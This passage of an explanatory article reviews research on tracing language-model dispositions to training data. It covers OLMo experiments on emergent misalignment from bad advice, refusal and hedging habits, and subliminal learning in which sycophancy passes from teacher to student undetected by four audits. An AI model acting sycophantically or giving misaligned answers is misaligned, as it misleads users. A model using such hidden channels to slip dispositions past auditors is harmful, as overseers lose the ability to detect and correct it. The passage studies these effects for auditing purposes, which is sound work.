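The last row comes close to tracing a disposition to its authors, but it doesn't show who was responsible. The researchers tried four ways of ranking the pairs, and each picked out a different four authors. If all 20 authors had contributed equally, removing four would discard about 37% of the pairs, compared with 8% for removing the top 30,000, and the extra loss of data alone may explain some of the larger fall. The damage also depends on GPT-4o's grading, because an author's compliant answers could cause it only if GPT-4o preferred them to a refusal.

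When methods produce different rankings, someone who wants to blame a particular author can choose a method that does so. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns of this risk and adds that one type of method alone may give an incomplete picture. But using several methods is expensive. For the OLMo data, the ranking by internal activity cost about $30 once the researchers had built the average, a gradient method cost $320, and a judge model cost $500. These figures exclude any retraining.

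Experiments by Paulo and colleagues suggest why removing the top-ranked answers often leaves much of a behaviour in place. They fine-tuned a 7B OLMo 3 model on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to unrelated test questions were misaligned. They then retrained the model with a fifth of the advice removed, 12 times for each way of choosing that fifth. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40%, removing a random fifth barely changed it, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%.

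The scores contain information, but the answers are largely interchangeable. Training on a random 5% of the advice made the model about as misaligned as training on all of it. Plain gradient similarity worked nearly as well as EK-FAC, which is encouraging for developers who don't have the compute to approximate the Hessian. But the most influential answers differed between models, and scores from one model worked less well on another, so an answer's influence depends on the student as well as on what the author wrote.

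### When no small set of answers is responsible

In an Alignment Forum post, Rosser and Lee tried to trace ordinary habits of tone, hedging, politics and refusal to particular training examples. They took a checkpoint of OLMo 3 from before its fine-tuning and fine-tuned it on about 25,000 of the examples that the Allen Institute had used. For each habit, they ranked the examples with several methods, including influence functions and a judge model, then removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained.

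For most habits, this worked no better than removing examples at random. The model still presented both sides, leaned liberal and used bold type. It also still told users that their feelings were valid, although only about 0.2% of the training examples combined "valid" with a word such as "feelings". Removing all bold type from the training data didn't reduce the amount of bold type in the model's answers either.

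A test showed that their methods weren't simply broken. The researchers mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless chats, and training on the mix made 18.7% of the model's answers misaligned. For each method, they then removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest.

| How the 6,000 were chosen | Risky advice among them | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
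| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Classifier on internal activity | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Judge model | 5,837 | 0.0% |

Refusal was the only ordinary habit that could be traced to particular training answers. Removing the top-ranked examples reduced it. Training on coding problems alone didn't produce it, but adding the top-ranked examples to those problems did. However, a model trained only on coding problems still leaned liberal and presented both sides.

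Rosser and Lee see two possible explanations. Each answer may contribute a little to the habits, or the model may already have learned them as part of a general assistant persona, which almost any fine-tuning brings out. They lean towards the second, partly because OLMo 3's earlier training had included the Tulu 3 data. In that case, some of the authors responsible wrote answers for an earlier stage of training, and searching the latest reference answers won't find them. The search might even have to include pre-training, since *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) links misaligned personas to stories about villains and domination in a collection of ordinary pre-training text.

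If a habit comes from many answers, the author may have a large effect on the model even though each answer has little. Suppose 10,000 answers by a cautious author raise a model's refusal rate by 10 points, each contributing equally. Removing a tenth of them would lower the rate by one point. If models trained with different random seeds vary by 4 points, detecting that change reliably would take about 250 models retrained with those answers and 250 without. An author-swap experiment replaces all 10,000 answers, so it needs only about three models trained on each author's answers.

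*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) shows how a signal can survive even when a developer knows which words to remove. A teacher model learned to favour a particular word, and a student model was trained on the teacher's token probabilities over random text, excluding the probability of that word. The student's probability of using the word still rose from almost zero to about 0.5, because the teacher had also raised the probabilities of similar words. Leaving out the 100 most similar words reduced the student's probability to 0.03, while leaving out 100 random words changed nothing.

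Sycophancy was harder to remove. Madl trained a teacher to agree with users' false claims, then trained students on its probabilities, leaving out words such as "yes" and "wrong". The students still acquired 63% of the teacher's sycophancy. Leaving out up to a thousand of the words that best predicted agreement didn't stop the transfer, and four audits failed to detect it. Nobody could have found the signal by searching for agreeable phrases, although it wasn't completely hidden, because the training prompts still contained users' claims.

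Hedging may behave more like the single word. In a small OLMo 2 chat model, the words whose probability post-training had raised most included "often", "usually" and "typically", along with "avoid", which Madl links to soft refusals. Madl then distilled a new student from the chat model, removing such a word from both the text and the training signal. The student still used the word about 1.7 times as often as the base model did. The effect is weak, but it means deleting an author's favourite hedges wouldn't entirely remove the habit. Madl found no reliable way to test a finished model for dispositions like the sycophancy in this experiment, and recommends controlling where the training data comes from instead.
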